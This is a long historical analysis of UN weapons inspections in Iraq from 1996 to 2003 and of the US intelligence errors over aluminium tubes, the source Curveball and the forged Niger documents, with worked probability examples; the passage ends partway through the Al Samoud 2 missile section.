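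In 1996 Ekéus and Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, agreed on special rules for inspecting sites Iraq considered sensitive. The United States complained that the rules were a concession, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who succeeded Ekéus, found that the rules prevented effective inspections and discussed new ones with Aziz in 1997. Iraq also kept inspectors out of certain presidential sites. In February 1998 Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, negotiated an agreement on access in Baghdad, but it soon broke down.

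UNSCOM had reason to look in such places because it had received detailed intelligence that Iraq was hiding all the parts of three nuclear weapons except the nuclear cores. The intelligence included the names of the Special Security Organization officers involved and the type of truck they used, according to another Washington Institute paper. In 1998, inspectors could check the story only by investigating that organisation, which guarded Saddam. The search after the 2003 invasion found no such weapons.

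On 5 August 1998 Iraq stopped UNSCOM's disarmament work, and on 31 October it also stopped the monitoring. Butler withdrew his staff on 11 November, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1999). Three days later, facing American and British threats of attack, Iraq promised full cooperation, and the inspectors returned on 17 November.

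Butler (1998), in *The Iraq Crisis*, reported that Iraq cooperated with most monitoring inspections over the following month. Iraq also let inspectors into every undeclared site they visited without notice, except one occupied by an exiled Iranian opposition group, which Iraq said was outside its authority. But it provided papers in response to only one of UNSCOM's twelve requests for documents.

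On 9 December inspectors went to a Ba'ath Party headquarters. UNSCOM had what Butler called "solid evidence" of banned material there. Iraq invoked the 1996 rules and demanded a letter stating what the team was looking for, and the two sides could not agree on access. The Intercept quotes a later CIA finding that Saddam was in the building and that Iraq refused entry "to prevent the inspectors from knowing his whereabouts". The inspectors outside could not have known whether Iraq was concealing his location or weapons.

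The team inspected six sites between 8 and 12 December. Iraq had emptied one of them, the former headquarters of the Special Security Organization, and Iraqi officials would not say where the contents were, possibly as another security precaution. Iraq also refused to release missile engine parts for laboratory analysis, even though the analysis would not have revealed Saddam's whereabouts.

On 15 December Butler reported that Iraq had not given the full cooperation it had promised. That evening he told the Security Council's president that he was withdrawing his staff for their safety. American and British air strikes began the next day. Iraq did not expel the inspectors that December, though later accounts often say it did. FAIR, an American media watchdog, found this error repeatedly in the Washington Post, which had reported the withdrawal correctly at the time. Iraq had, however, twice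 halted UNSCOM's work that year, and it refused to let the inspectors back after the bombing.

### Iraq's complaint and UNSCOM's reply

Iraq had long complained that UNSCOM was collecting information for hostile purposes, and for a time it banned American inspectors. The air strikes made this complaint more credible. The Intercept reports that the United States used UNSCOM's data to choose targets, many of them unrelated to banned weapons, and that the US Air Force later confirmed this. One of the main targets on the first night was Saddam's sleeping quarters outside Baghdad, according to *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (Arkin, 1999), though this does not show that inspectors had located them.

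UNSCOM replied that Iraq's concealment had made intrusive inspections necessary, and wrote in January 1999 that "a far less searching inquiry" would have been enough if Iraq had disclosed its programmes honestly. For example, Iraq had removed 197 pieces of glass equipment from its main chemical weapons plant before inspectors arrived in 1991, then moved them around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996.

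In June 1998 the Iraqi presidential adviser Al-Saadi, in *The Concealment Theory and Priority Issues*, blamed Kamel, who had been dead for more than two years, and other individuals for hiding documents and materials. But according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, Iraq conceded the following month that it had misled UNSCOM for the past two years about how it had destroyed missile engine parts.

Each side was therefore right about the other. UNSCOM's reply justifies listening to the officials who ran the concealment, even though the same recordings could have helped a coup, but it does not justify the hidden antennas, which collected ordinary military traffic that UNSCOM neither wanted nor received.

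### Why some agreements may be impossible

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control often fails because of this conflict between transparency and security. Inspections that reassure one country may also show it how to attack the other. When they do, no agreement may be workable, even if both countries would prefer one to an arms race or a war.

In their model, country B can arm in secret, and country A wants to prevent it. Without an agreement, B arms to force A to offer it better terms, and A may respond by building up its own forces or attacking. Arming and fighting use up both countries' resources, so an agreement would save resources, *S*, part of which A could use to reward B for not arming.

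B will comply only if cheating puts enough of that reward at risk. Leaving out the model's discounting of future payoffs, an agreement can satisfy this requirement only if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces weapons within one round, and τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *G* is what B gains from having the weapons rather than being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying to make them. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. With invented values of λ = 0.2, *S* = 10, *G* = 30 and *k* = 1, τ has to be at least 0.375. If spies and satellites can make τ that high, A does not need inspectors. Otherwise B has to open up until τ is high enough.

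Giving A more access may also improve its prospects in a war with B. Beyond some level of access, A would rather attack than continue to reward B. Suppose the other values stay fixed and A reaches this point when τ is 0.6. An agreement would then be possible at any level of access that gives a τ between 0.375 and 0.6. If A reaches this point at 0.3, no level would work, because B would be too exposed before A was reassured.

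If inspections revealed nothing useful in a war, the two countries in the model could always reach an agreement, however quickly B could arm. With good enough inspections, A would see cheating at once and be no worse off militarily than without an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman apply this argument to Iraq. Iraq still had the experts to rebuild its programmes, and the United States could not reliably monitor it from outside. Inspectors would have had to search Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Organization while the United States was supporting his opponents. Coe and Vaynman write that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such places. Butler's last report broadly fits this pattern. It describes cooperation at most factories and disputes at party and security offices.

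The argument is less convincing about why Iraq ended cooperation altogether. On 31 October Iraq also stopped routine monitoring, much of which posed little danger to Saddam. In his letter of 14 November, Aziz complained that the Security Council had not offered a clear and fair route to lifting the oil embargo. Pauly's chapter on Iraq, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, finds from captured records that Iraq's leaders had stopped expecting sanctions relief. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, had rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made Saddam's overthrow official American policy.

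The bargain Coe and Vaynman describe depends on the United States being willing to reward Iraq. If it was not, there could have been no agreement even if inspectors had leaked nothing. This explanation overlaps with the one based on espionage, since a government that wanted to overthrow Saddam had less reason to lift sanctions and more use for what inspectors saw.

Coe and Vaynman also assume in their model that monitoring never makes a compliant country look guilty. They say that occasional false alarms would not change their results much, but that frequent ones would make agreements harder to sustain. Iraq was especially likely to cause false alarms because it was missing records. They answer that enough inspectors could have satisfied the United States, and cite the Iraq Survey Group's search as evidence. But the Survey Group worked in an occupied country, with prisoners and captured files.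 Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that there would have been no war without the trade-off is therefore too strong.

Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. In talks on the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles, the United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Some proposals for monitoring AI chips also try to limit what inspectors learn.

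### What UNMOVIC changed

Coe and Vaynman discuss another remedy, an independent monitor that reveals only whether a country is complying. UNSCOM was supposed to be independent, but Iraq had good reason not to trust it. In March 1999 the Amorim panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible. The Security Council created UNMOVIC that December, with France, Russia and China abstaining.

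| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | Lent and paid by governments | Employed by the UN, with a reserve list of inspectors from more than 50 countries |
| **Training** | Three days for chief inspectors | Several weeks for all inspectors |
| **Satellite pictures** | Almost all from governments | Mostly bought from commercial suppliers |
| **Analysis** | Done by the same staff who planned and ran inspections | Done by a separate division |

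These changes made UNMOVIC harder to staff. It kept only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff and, unlike UNSCOM, could not rely on governments to lend it specialists for free. It also had to balance the need for scarce weapons expertise against the need to recruit from many countries.

UNSCOM's analysts had seen the sites for themselves, but constant preparation for inspections left them little time to study what they had collected. UNMOVIC solved this problem by separating analysis from field operations, but the split risked leaving analysts unfamiliar with the sites and inspectors unaware of how others used their data. UNMOVIC meant to prevent this by rotating people between the two divisions. During the inspections of 2002 and 2003, the divisions instead competed for the same few experienced people, who were needed both to lead teams in Iraq and to write reports for the Security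 Council.

UNMOVIC also became more independent of individual governments, but the Council supervised it more closely. The Washington Institute reported that some Council members, wanting to placate Iraq, were already pressing UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, not to appoint experienced arms control specialists, and that he was resisting. UNMOVIC was still not self-sufficient, since it used American U-2 and French Mirage aircraft, provided free of charge. A UN contract also could not stop an inspector from secretly reporting to a government.

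## The October 2002 estimate: aluminium tubes and the source called Curveball

After the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, American intelligence agencies had few ways to see what was happening in its factories and laboratories. At the end of 2000 they had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative form of joint assessment, in which most of them judged that Iraq had restarted the programme and that it had chemical and biological weapons. Much of the new evidence came from a purchase of aluminium tubes and from an Iraqi asylum seeker code-named Curveball.

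### What the agencies concluded

Senator Richard Durbin asked for the estimate on 9 September 2002 and wanted it within three weeks. The agencies usually take several months to write one, but the drafters reused existing papers, and the agencies' representatives met only once to settle the text. *Case Study*, the presidential commission's 2005 account, concludes that the hurry did not substantially change the judgements. But the government's joint committee on foreign nuclear programmes, which might have clarified the dispute over the tubes, never managed to meet.

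The White House released the estimate's main findings in July 2003, and the Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces them.

| Field | What most agencies judged | Confidence | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear** | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case. The Energy Department agreed about the programme but not about the tubes |
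| **Biological** | Iraq had biological weapons, and most parts of its programme were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War | High | None |
| **Chemical** | Iraq had chemical weapons, had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 tonnes of agent | High | None |
| **Delivery** | Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN range limit and was developing drones, probably to spread biological agents | High for the missiles | Air Force intelligence thought the drones were mainly for reconnaissance |

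The agencies had low confidence in their predictions of when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda, and they acknowledged that they lacked "specific information on many key aspects" of the programmes. But the confidence ratings were confusing. The agencies had moderate confidence in their forecast of a nuclear weapon but high confidence that Iraq was continuing its nuclear programme. They stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding that programme before admitting on page 13 that they knew less about it than they had before the Gulf War.

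The State Department's bureau thought Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and was making "at least a limited effort" to keep or acquire the means to build them. But it did not see an organised programme, so it refused to guess when one might produce a bomb. This was closer to the truth than the majority view, though the Iraq Survey Group later found no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme.

A public version of the estimate appeared a week before Congress voted on the use of force. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compared the two texts. The public version omitted "we judge" and "we assess" from five findings, which turned opinions into statements of fact. It also omitted the confidence ratings and the named dissents. Some omissions made it less alarming, such as the removal of a judgement that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered agents.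 According to the commission, the White House had asked for a public paper in May, before work on the estimate began. The drafters worked on the two papers separately and dropped caveats while reconciling them.

President George W. Bush was told more about the disagreement than the public was. National Journal (2006) reported that in early October 2002 he received a one-page summary stating that the Energy and State Departments thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, later told The New York Times that he had made clear to the White House that the nuclear case was weaker than the chemical and biological ones.

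### Tubes for rockets or for centrifuges

In early 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy called 7075-T6. UN rules barred Iraq from importing tubes of that strength and width for any purpose, because they could serve as rotors, the spinning cylinders inside gas centrifuges. Officials abroad seized a shipment of about 2,000 that summer.

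On 10 April the CIA reported that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The next day the Energy Department, which employs most of the government's nuclear experts, replied that rockets were a more likely use. By 9 May it had identified the rocket as the Nasser 81, an 81 mm artillery rocket that Iraq had been making from such tubes since the 1980s. Iraq had shown inspectors a stock of more than 66,000 of these tubes in 1996.

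The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) gives the measurements. Jesse Beams and Gernot Zippe pioneered centrifuge design, and the Zippe column shows the version of his design closest to Iraq's tubes.

| | Tubes Iraq sought in 2001 | Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | Beams rotor | Zippe rotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
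| **Length** | 900 mm | 900 mm | About 900 mm | 332 mm |
| **Outer diameter** | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76.2 mm | 76.2 mm |
| **Inner diameter** | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 69.85 mm | 74.2 mm |
| **Wall thickness** | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 3.175 mm | 1 mm |
| **Material** | 7075-T6 aluminium | 7075-T6 aluminium | Duralumin | 2000-series aluminium |

The tubes matched the rockets exactly. They resembled the Beams rotor in length and wall thickness and the Zippe rotor in inner diameter, but they did not fit either design. When Energy Department analysts asked the CIA's centrifuge analyst which design Iraq was supposed to be building, he answered that the Iraqis were "tricky". The CIA's chart in the estimate left out the rocket tubes, so readers could compare the purchase only with centrifuges. The chart also listed the wall thickness of Zippe's rotor as up to 2.8 mm, although Zippe had told the Energy Department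 analysts that his walls were never thicker than 1 mm.

The CIA argued that Iraq would build what it could, even if that meant an inefficient older design. Before 1991 Iraq had experimented with thick-walled aluminium rotors, the only kind it had built without much foreign help. But Beams had never got his machine beyond a pilot plant. With German help, Iraq had also built a carbon-fibre prototype with four to five times the enriching capacity of a machine based on the new tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the tube-based machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. Each would also have needed end caps and bearings, and the Senate committee received no intelligence that Iraq was trying to buy them.

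All the agencies agreed that Iraq could adapt the tubes for centrifuges, and the CIA paid contractors to spin one. They reached 60,000 revolutions per minute, which the agencies cited in the estimate as a rough sign that the tubes were suitable. A working machine of this size would have to run at about 90,000. The stress in a spinning tube rises with the square of its speed:

(60,000 ÷ 90,000)² = 0.44

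The test therefore put less than half the working stress on the tube. In January 2003 the contractors tried higher speeds. In 31 tests, only one sample ran at 90,000 revolutions per minute without visible damage, and it ran for 65 minutes. The samples they ran to failure broke at between 96,000 and 100,100. Energy Department analysts wanted a margin of about 20 per cent, or 108,000 revolutions per minute, because centrifuges have to run continuously for years. One of them compared the test to revving a car engine briefly and concluding that the car could cross the country at that engine speed.

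The estimate also relied on the National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's specialists in conventional weapons, who judged that Iraq had asked for much greater precision than a rocket needed. But their two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, Iraq's copy of the Italian Medusa rocket, or how precisely either rocket had to be made. Both rockets used 7075-T6 aluminium. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications, but the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The CIA's centrifuge analyst told Senate staff that he had twice tried to get information about the rocket.

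Iraq's specifications for the tubes were unusually tight for a rocket, but looser than centrifuge makers normally want. American rocket engineers told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the tubes were "perfectly usable" and that an inexperienced designer might well ask for too much precision. The Iraq Survey Group later heard in Baghdad that the rockets were inaccurate, that senior officials wanted quick results, and that engineers who feared blame tightened the specifications without working out what was wrong. This does not fully explain why, just before the war, Iraq was accepting poorer, locally made tubes for the same rockets while still trying to buy the better ones abroad.

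Other details also suggested that the tubes were for rockets. Iraq wanted them anodised, or given a hard oxide coating. The US Department of Energy explained in a technical note of 13 September 2002 that this was standard for rockets but unnecessary, and even a nuisance, in a centrifuge. Iraq had also tested tubes with internal pressure. The department pointed out that a burning rocket motor stresses its casing in this way, and that a centrifuge maker would be more likely to test for balance and strength at speed. In the estimate, the majority cited the same pressure tests as evidence for centrifuges, because the stress was similar to that in a spinning rotor.

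The majority also took the price Iraq had agreed to pay, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of a project of national importance. When an Energy Department analyst asked an American manufacturer for a quote on similar tubes without the tight specifications, the price was $19.27 each.

### The cover story and the count of agencies

Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, which was true. The Army's specialists called this "a poorly disguised cover story", and the CIA told senior officials that Iraq had invented it to hide a nuclear purpose. Analysts in some offices treated Iraq's explanation as further evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges.

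How far a statement should move an analyst depends on a ratio:

P(Iraq says "rockets" | centrifuges) ÷ P(Iraq says "rockets" | rockets)

A government buying tubes for rockets would almost certainly say so. Even if a government building centrifuges would always tell the same lie, Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets was at most slightly more likely if they were really for centrifuges. Analysts who expected Iraq to lie could reasonably ignore the statement, but not count it as evidence for centrifuges. They also had the tubes' dimensions, which did not depend on Iraq's honesty in 2001. Iraq might have chosen rocket dimensions as a disguise, but the tubes would then have made poor centrifuge rotors and would still have been illegal to import.

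The phrase "most agencies" in the estimate hid another weakness, which was that those agencies disagreed about the evidence. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said that without the tubes they would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from other purchases, the reassignment of nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites and reports about uranium.

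| | The tubes are for centrifuges | The other evidence is enough by itself | Iraq is rebuilding its programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Energy Department** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **State Department** | No | No | No |

Each reason is rejected in two of the three rows, yet the conclusion is accepted in two of them. A reader who saw only the last column would think the case was stronger than it was. The other evidence was also weak. For example, the agencies cited Iraq's plan for a magnet factory and wrote that many of its staff came from the old centrifuge programme. Those staff had worked on the electromagnetic method, and the reports linked the magnets to missiles.

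### The forged Niger documents

The uranium reports came from a foreign intelligence service, which told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tonnes of uranium concentrate. The agencies mentioned the deal in the body of the estimate but not the main findings, and said they could not confirm whether Iraq had obtained any uranium. The State Department's bureau called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious". In the rush, the editors mistakenly put this dissent in the section on tubes.

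On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers that supposedly recorded the agreement. CIA analysts did not get copies until months later, and even then they did not examine them closely. In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, Bush said that the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa. When the IAEA finally received the papers, it recognised them as forgeries within hours. They contained forged signatures and wrong official titles, and one referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Lord Butler (not the Richard Butler who ran UNSCOM), who led an official review of British intelligence in 2004, accepted that Britain had other grounds for its statement. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

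### Curveball's mobile laboratories

The biological case depended even more heavily on one source. Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer named Rafid al-Janabi who had sought asylum in Germany. In *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, an essay for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, the former inspector Robert Kelley identifies him and the German intelligence service that handled him. Curveball said that Iraq had put biological weapons plants on trucks to hide them from inspectors and that he had worked on the project. He also claimed to have been present in 1998 when an accident at one of the plants killed twelve people.

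German officers questioned Curveball and passed summaries to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The agency's human intelligence service made no attempt to check who he was or whether he could have known what he claimed. Its officials regarded the service as a "conduit" and thought analysts should decide whether to believe him. The analysts could judge whether his descriptions made technical sense, but they could not investigate him.

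American assessments became firmer as the reports accumulated. In December 2000 the agencies wrote that a single credible source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but warned that they could not confirm it. In October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. By September 2002 Tenet was telling senators that "we know" Iraq had mobile production units. In the estimate, the agencies stated that Iraq had biological weapons, having earlier judged only that it could have them.

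The analysts had some reasons to believe Curveball. His descriptions were detailed, and American contractors who built a version of his design found that it worked. UNSCOM had also found Iraqi military papers on mobile fermentation. But a workable design did not show that Iraq had built it. Satellite pictures confirmed that some of the buildings he described existed, though this showed at most that he had visited them. A CIA operations officer also suspected that some of his knowledge came from published sources.

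American interrogators did not question Curveball before the war. The Germans said he refused to speak to Americans and knew no English. One American met him briefly in May 2000 for a medical test, and that meeting led to the first of several warnings that the commission later traced.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | The American who meets Curveball finds that he speaks excellent English and seems to have a hangover | CIA analysts hear of this informally and keep their view |
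| 2001 | Satellite pictures show a wall across the path that he said the trucks used | Analysts suggest that Iraq put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites |
| April 2002 | A second foreign service writes that some of his behaviour is typical of fabricators, though it still believes much of his account | Analysts remain confident |
| Autumn 2002 | Over lunch, a German representative tells a CIA division chief that Curveball has had a breakdown and may be a fabricator | The chief says he told three CIA offices; the estimate contains no warning |
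| 19 December 2002 | A CIA operations officer argues that nobody has properly checked him | A weapons analyst defends him, and the official who called the meeting accepts her view |
| 27 January 2003 | The CIA's station in Germany reports that no one can verify his information | His claims stay in the speech that Colin Powell is preparing |

The German representative at the lunch warned that his service would deny his doubts if anyone asked officially, because it did not want to be embarrassed. In December the service again refused the CIA access to Curveball but agreed to let the United States use his information publicly, provided it protected the source.

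Powell spent several days before his speech removing claims he thought were weak. The CIA division chief said he struck Curveball's material from a draft and told John McLaughlin, the agency's deputy director, that the source might be a fabricator. He also said he raised the problem with Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin remembered no such conversation, and Tenet denied discussing Curveball with the division chief. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard some form of the doubts, but it found no evidence that anyone told Powell.

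On 5 February 2003 Powell told the Security Council about an eyewitness, an Iraqi chemical engineer, and cited three other sources who supported the engineer's story. Powell introduced his presentation as "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence".

### One source counted several times

The other three sources gave the claim much less support than Powell's audience could have known. Each had supplied a single report on mobile laboratories. One was associated with the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice in May 2002 that this source was a fabricator, but it had not withdrawn his report, and analysts started using it again within two months. An agency official who knew about the notice attended the meetings to check Powell's speech, but he did not realise that one passage relied on the same man.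 Another source retracted his story after the war. The Americans never learned who had given the third his information.

The value of agreement between sources depends on whether they are independent. Let *L* be how many times more likely a source is to report a laboratory if it exists than if it does not. For independent reports, the effects multiply:

odds after *n* independent reports = odds before × *L*ⁿ

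If the odds start even and *L* is 3, four independent reports raise them to 81 to 1, a probability of about 99 per cent. If all four come from the same person, they may be worth little more than one report, which gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. By the same reasoning, Curveball's hundredth report gave analysts very little evidence about whether he was honest.

Readers could not make this correction because the agencies attributed the finding to "multiple sensitive sources". In the president's daily intelligence briefings, a series of articles from one source likewise looked like a series of confirmations. CIA analysts often could not tell from the reports whether several had come from one person. Western intelligence services also exchanged reports without identifying the sources, so one service could mistake its own information for another's.

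Evidence gathered after the war discredited Curveball's story. Former supervisors said that he had lost his job in 1995, the year the project supposedly began, and travel records showed that he was abroad at the time of the accident he claimed to have seen. When the CIA questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports in May. It suspected that he had invented the story to get asylum. American analysts had accepted his false account without ever interviewing him. UN inspectors had earlier questioned Hussein Kamel in person but set aside his true statement that the weapons were gone.

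### How suspicion became a presumption

The commission found that by 2002 analysts had moved from reasonably suspecting that Iraq had banned weapons to demanding proof that it did not. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a reliable, very well-placed human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

The Security Council's rule that Iraq had to prove it had disarmed was a defensible basis for deciding whether to lift sanctions, but analysts could not use it to estimate how likely Iraq was to have weapons.

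Once analysts presumed Iraq was guilty, they could explain almost any contrary evidence as deception. They did this with the rocket explanation and with the wall at Curveball's site. When satellite images showed no mobile plant at a place another source had named, analysts assumed Iraq was hiding it. The CIA even wrote in a memorandum that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden".

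As with the searches before 1991, failing to find the laboratories should have made analysts less sure that they existed, even if only slightly. Good concealment reduces how much a failed search should lower confidence, but it cannot make a failed search a reason for more confidence.

Analysts built the chemical case by basing one uncertain judgement on another. From March 2002, satellite pictures showed tanker trucks at Iraqi ammunition depots. Iraq had used the same type of truck to support chemical weapons in the 1980s, so analysts inferred that it was moving chemical munitions. Because there were many trucks, they inferred that the weapons had already reached the army. From this they concluded that Iraq had added to its stockpile in the past year and had therefore resumed production. If each of these three inferences had a 70 per cent chance of being right, given the one before, the chance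 that all three were right would have been about 34 per cent. In the estimate, the agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical weapons and wrote that it had added much of the stockpile in the past year.

The analysts also misread satellite images. The United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, but the analysts did not know how large the increase was. Some of the apparent rise in activity may have come only from taking more photographs. After the war, the agency responsible for satellite imagery concluded that the trucks in the images had probably been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

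The agencies based the estimated size of the stockpile largely on gaps in Iraq's old accounts. In 1999 they used these gaps to estimate a stock of 10 to 100 tonnes, and added that Iraq could make another 200 tonnes from unaccounted-for chemicals. No one had seen a stockpile as large as the 2002 upper limit of 500 tonnes, which the agencies based on practical considerations such as how much Iraq had held before the Gulf War and how much it could deliver.

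Curveball influenced this judgement too. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. The reports of mobile biological plants pushed them back, because a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

The approaching war also pushed analysts towards the worst case, because they knew that American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. Assuming the worst makes sense when deciding whether to issue soldiers with protective suits, since an unnecessary suit costs little, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to go to war. The analysts did not tell readers of the estimate that they had leaned towards the worst case.

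### Poor method or political pressure

The official reviews mostly blamed poor methods. The commission found no case in which political pressure had changed an analyst's judgement, and every analyst it questioned denied that this had happened. The Senate committee also found no evidence that officials had coerced analysts, though three of its Democratic members argued that the report neglected the intense pressure on the agencies. Lord Butler's review found no deliberate distortion in Britain, but concluded that the government had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was justified.

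These findings are narrower than they may seem, because the commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence put off comparing officials' public statements with the intelligence until a later phase, and the White House refused to let it see the president's daily briefings. Interviews are also a weak test for subtle pressure, because analysts may sincerely believe a conclusion without knowing how much they were influenced by what their superiors wanted to hear.

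Robert Jervis, an American political scientist who studied intelligence failures, also doubted that politics was the main cause. He pointed out that foreign services, including those of governments that opposed the war, believed much the same about Iraq, and that American agencies had resisted strong pressure to find an operational alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda. He thought better methods would have made the analysts less certain but probably would not have led them to the right answer. The foreign services' agreement is weaker support for his argument than it seems, because they had shared so much information that it was partly another case of counting the same sources more than once.

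Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, put more weight on politics. He argued after the war that the administration had already chosen its policy and used intelligence to justify it. In his account, analysts knew which conclusions their superiors would welcome, and this could influence them even if nobody gave an order. The officer in that post told the commission about a "zeitgeist" in which analysts expected war, but said he did not see how they could have reached a different conclusion with the intelligence they had.

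Two other political scientists focused on the public campaign for war. Joshua Rovner argued that leaders committed to a disputed policy want intelligence agencies to endorse it, and that in 2002 this pushed the agencies towards greater certainty and an appearance of agreement. Chaim Kaufmann argued that the administration exaggerated the threat and used its control of secret intelligence to dominate the debate, which left critics unable to check its claims.

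The timing helps to separate these explanations. Curveball's reports led American agencies to raise their assessment of the biological threat in 2000, before Bush took office. The CIA made its mistake about the tubes in April 2001, five months before the attacks of 11 September. The campaign for war cannot have caused either error. Pressure also did not prevent the State Department's bureau, the Energy Department and Air Force intelligence from recording dissents.

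The later hardening of the agencies' judgement is harder to explain by method alone. In December 2001 they wrote only that recent purchases suggested "possible preparation" for uranium enrichment. Ten months later most of them stated that Iraq had been rebuilding its nuclear programme since about the end of 1998. They had no direct report of Saddam deciding to do so, and their main evidence was still the tubes. An Energy Department analyst denied any political pressure, but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding. This suggests that political considerations affected at least one agency's vote with the majority on the nuclear question, even if no official asked for that vote.

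Kelley describes a similar reluctance to hear from UN inspectors. When he asked a contact at the US mission in Vienna why the inspectors' findings were not reaching policymakers, the contact advised him to give up because "they don't want to hear what you have to say". This is Kelley's own recollection, and he was defending his side's work.

CIA managers also discouraged dissent, for reasons that may have had little to do with Iraq. Weapons analysts told the commission that their managers rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus. In an April 2004 survey, 17 per cent of staff in the CIA's weapons centre said some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23 per cent across the agency's analytical branch. After the invasion, one analyst argued that Curveball had lied and another pressed for a new assessment of Iraq's chemical programme. Both said they were made to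 leave the centre.

Poor method therefore better explains why the agencies misjudged the tubes and believed Curveball. Political pressure probably did more to make them sound certain and to keep their disagreements from the public. Without that pressure, they would probably still have told Congress that Iraq had some banned weapons, but with less confidence.

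## The inspections of 2002 and 2003 and the search after the invasion

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a last chance to disarm and required it to cooperate "immediately, unconditionally and actively". Inspectors from UNMOVIC and the IAEA started work in Iraq on 27 November, about eight weeks after the American agencies finished their estimate, and could check many of its claims on site. They made their last inspections on 17 March 2003, two days before the invasion began.

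### Nearly four months of access

The IAEA carried out 237 inspections at 148 locations, including 27 it had not inspected before, and entered more than 1,600 buildings, according to its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new, according to its final report on the period, as cited in the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003).

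Iraq let IAEA inspectors into every place they asked to see, including presidential compounds and private homes, without delay or conditions. Disputes over such places had helped to end UNSCOM four years earlier. Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, told the Security Council on 7 March that his inspectors had far less trouble getting into sites than UNSCOM had. An American invasion force was then assembling in the region, and he thought the easier access "may well be due to the strong outside pressure".

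Inspectors found it harder to interview people. UNMOVIC asked 54 Iraqi scientists for private interviews, and 14 took place. Nuclear scientists at first refused to meet the IAEA without an Iraqi official present. Later they came alone but insisted on taping the conversation, and in the end only two spoke without a tape recorder.

The IAEA also searched in ways that needed less help from Iraqis. Its radiation survey vehicle covered about 8,000 kilometres. The agency sampled the main rivers with methods sensitive enough to detect the radioactive materials that Iraqi hospitals used lawfully. It found every critical machine tool that inspectors had tagged before they left in 1998, and copied about 100 gigabytes of data from trading companies and factory purchasing departments.

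### The missile that flew too far

The clearest breach was the Al Samoud 2, which Iraq developed while the inspectors were away. It was an enlarged version of the missile whose range Iraq had given as 149 kilometres in the 1990s. Iraq increased the missile's diameter from 500 to 760 millimetres and powered it with engines from the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. According to UNMOVIC (2003), Iraq had imported around 380 of these engines outside the UN's controls and stripped parts from about 180 of its own SA-2s.

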